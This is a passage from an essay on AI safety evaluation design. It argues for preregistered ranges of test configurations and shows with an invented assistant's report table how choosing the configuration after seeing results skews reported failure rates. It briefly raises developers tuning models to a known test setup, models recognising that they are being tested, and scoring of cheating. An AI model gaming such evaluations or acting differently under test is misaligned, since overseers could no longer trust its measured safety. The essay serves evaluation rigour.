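A single configuration is also easier to reproduce than several. An outside team has to rebuild the prompts, tools, software and scoring, and each extra configuration adds chances for error. A simple test that three laboratories have repeated may be more useful than an elaborate one that nobody else can run.

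The strongest argument for one fixed configuration is that it prevents developers from choosing the settings after seeing the results. Suppose a system's true failure rate is exactly 5% in each of eight configurations. The evaluator runs 500 cases in each and, as in the earlier grid, passes the system if it fails 16 or fewer. A single configuration passes by luck about 3.5% of the time. At least one of the eight passes about 25% of the time, and the lowest of the eight measured rates averages about 3.6%. A developer who reported only the lowest rate would make a system at the limit look comfortably safe.

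In this example, all the configurations are equally bad. In the SafetyRepro grid they really differed, and the choice of configuration alone could reverse which model looked safer. When configurations differ like this, a developer who can choose one afterwards doesn't need luck to get a favorable result. A single configuration that everyone agreed on beforehand prevents that choice.

### A range chosen in advance

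A single fixed configuration protects against selective reporting only if evaluators choose it before they see results. Otherwise, an evaluator can try eight configurations in private and publish one of them as the standard test. The remedy is preregistration, which the International Network describes as best practice. Evaluators document and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work on the model. They can do this for eight configurations as well as for one.

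A list of configurations can even give better protection. Suppose the evaluator announces that the system passes only if every configuration on the list passes. If the true failure rate is above 5% in any of them, that configuration has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the system also has at most a 5% chance, however many configurations are added. But as with any large grid, a safe system will fail by chance more often.

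A range chosen in advance also keeps results mostly comparable, because the evaluator runs the same list on every model and compares them one configuration at a time. The old base case stays on the list, so new results can still be compared with past ones. With a budget of 4,000 cases, for example, the assistant's evaluator could give 2,000 to the base case and 500 each to long conversations, tools, long conversations with tools, and a missing system prompt. The standard error for a change in the base case from 2.0% to 3.5% would be 0.5 points, instead of 0.4 with all 4,000 cases, and the change would still be noticeable. The evaluator would also see about 45 failures in the 500 long conversations with tools, far too many to be due to chance.

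Supporters of fixed setups already accept some variation. METR uses more than one scaffold, and OpenAI allows a fixed set of harnesses for comparisons if evaluators choose the set in advance. OpenAI says a custom harness for every task and system would be the ideal way to get the most out of each, but is currently impractical. The practical disagreement is therefore about how many setups to include.

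Reporting a range costs more than reporting a single base case, and people will argue about which settings belong on the list. A public list can also go out of date or become a target for training. A developer who knows that the test uses 70-message conversations could improve the model at exactly that length. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping most of the list constant and drawing a few new configurations at random once the model is final. The new configurations can't extend the series of past results, but they can show whether the fixed ones still represent how the model behaves.

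An evaluator can reasonably use one fixed configuration to rank two models or to check that an update hasn't made a product worse. But a claim that a system stays within a limit usually covers everything that customers and attackers will do with it. Testing only one configuration is less work in that case because it leaves out most of the evidence.

### What developers report

Recent reports vary some settings, but usually one at a time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers ordinary use and simulated attacks, but includes little about the configurations between them. Its card for GPT-6 Astra includes a sweep of one setting, the number of attempts an attacker makes. METR also varied one setting, the rule for scoring cheating, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

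Outside evaluators depend on what developers let them see. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5. It also asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, so that the results include an interface people use. That is a sensible minimum, but it gives testers a shared base case without a shared range of settings.

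Princeton University researchers found that current evaluations focus almost exclusively on accuracy and report little about how results vary between runs or with changes in wording. They also warn that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can distort measures of reliability even more than they distort accuracy. Evaluators should therefore check the test items before they start reporting variation.

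### A report entry for the invented assistant

A report on a range can be short. If the assistant's evaluator ran 1,000 independent cases in each of the eight configurations and measured exactly the failure rates used so far, the entry could fit in one table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The failure rate is below 5% in every tested configuration |
| Verdict | Not supported |
| Base case | 10-message conversation, no tools, system prompt in place: 2.0% (95% upper bound 2.9%) |
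| Tested range | All eight combinations of 10 or 70 messages, tools off or on, and system prompt in place or removed |
| Reasons for the range | Users hold both short chats and long working sessions; the product ships with and without tools; an attacker may get around the system prompt |
| Held constant | Model version, harness version, temperature, judge and judge instructions |
| Above the limit | 2 of 8: long conversations with tools (9.0%), and the same without the system prompt (12.0%) |
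| Not shown to be below the limit | 1 of 8: long conversations without tools or system prompt (4.0%, upper bound 5.2%) |
| Worst case | 12.0% (95% interval 10% to 14%) |
| Weighted result | 2.8% (95% interval 2.3% to 3.3%) if 20% of conversations are long, 30% have tools and 10% lack the system prompt, all independently |
| Other assumptions about use | The weighted result runs from 2.3% to 5.8%, and the share of use above the limit from 1% to 48% |
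| Not tested | Other conversation lengths, other languages, other temperatures, reworded judge instructions, repeated attempts by an attacker, and whether the model recognised the test |
| Repeat the test if | The deployer adds a tool, the provider updates the model, or usage records show more long conversations with tools than assumed |

The intervals cover only sampling noise, so the interval around the weighted result is narrower than the range of results under different assumptions about use. Usage records might reduce the uncertainty in that result, but more test cases would do little.

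It is easy to leave out the line for results not shown to be below the limit. The measured rate of 4.0% would count as a pass in a simple table of scores, but 1,000 cases aren't enough to rule out a true rate above the 5% limit. If the same rate held over 2,000 cases, the upper bound on the true rate would fall to about 4.8%.

With only the base case, the developer would have released the assistant with an apparent margin of 3 points. With the full entry, the developer could switch off the tools in long conversations, test the doubtful configuration on another 1,000 cases, and then ask for approval of the remaining six configurations. The evaluator would need 9,000 cases in all, compared with 1,000 for the base case alone.
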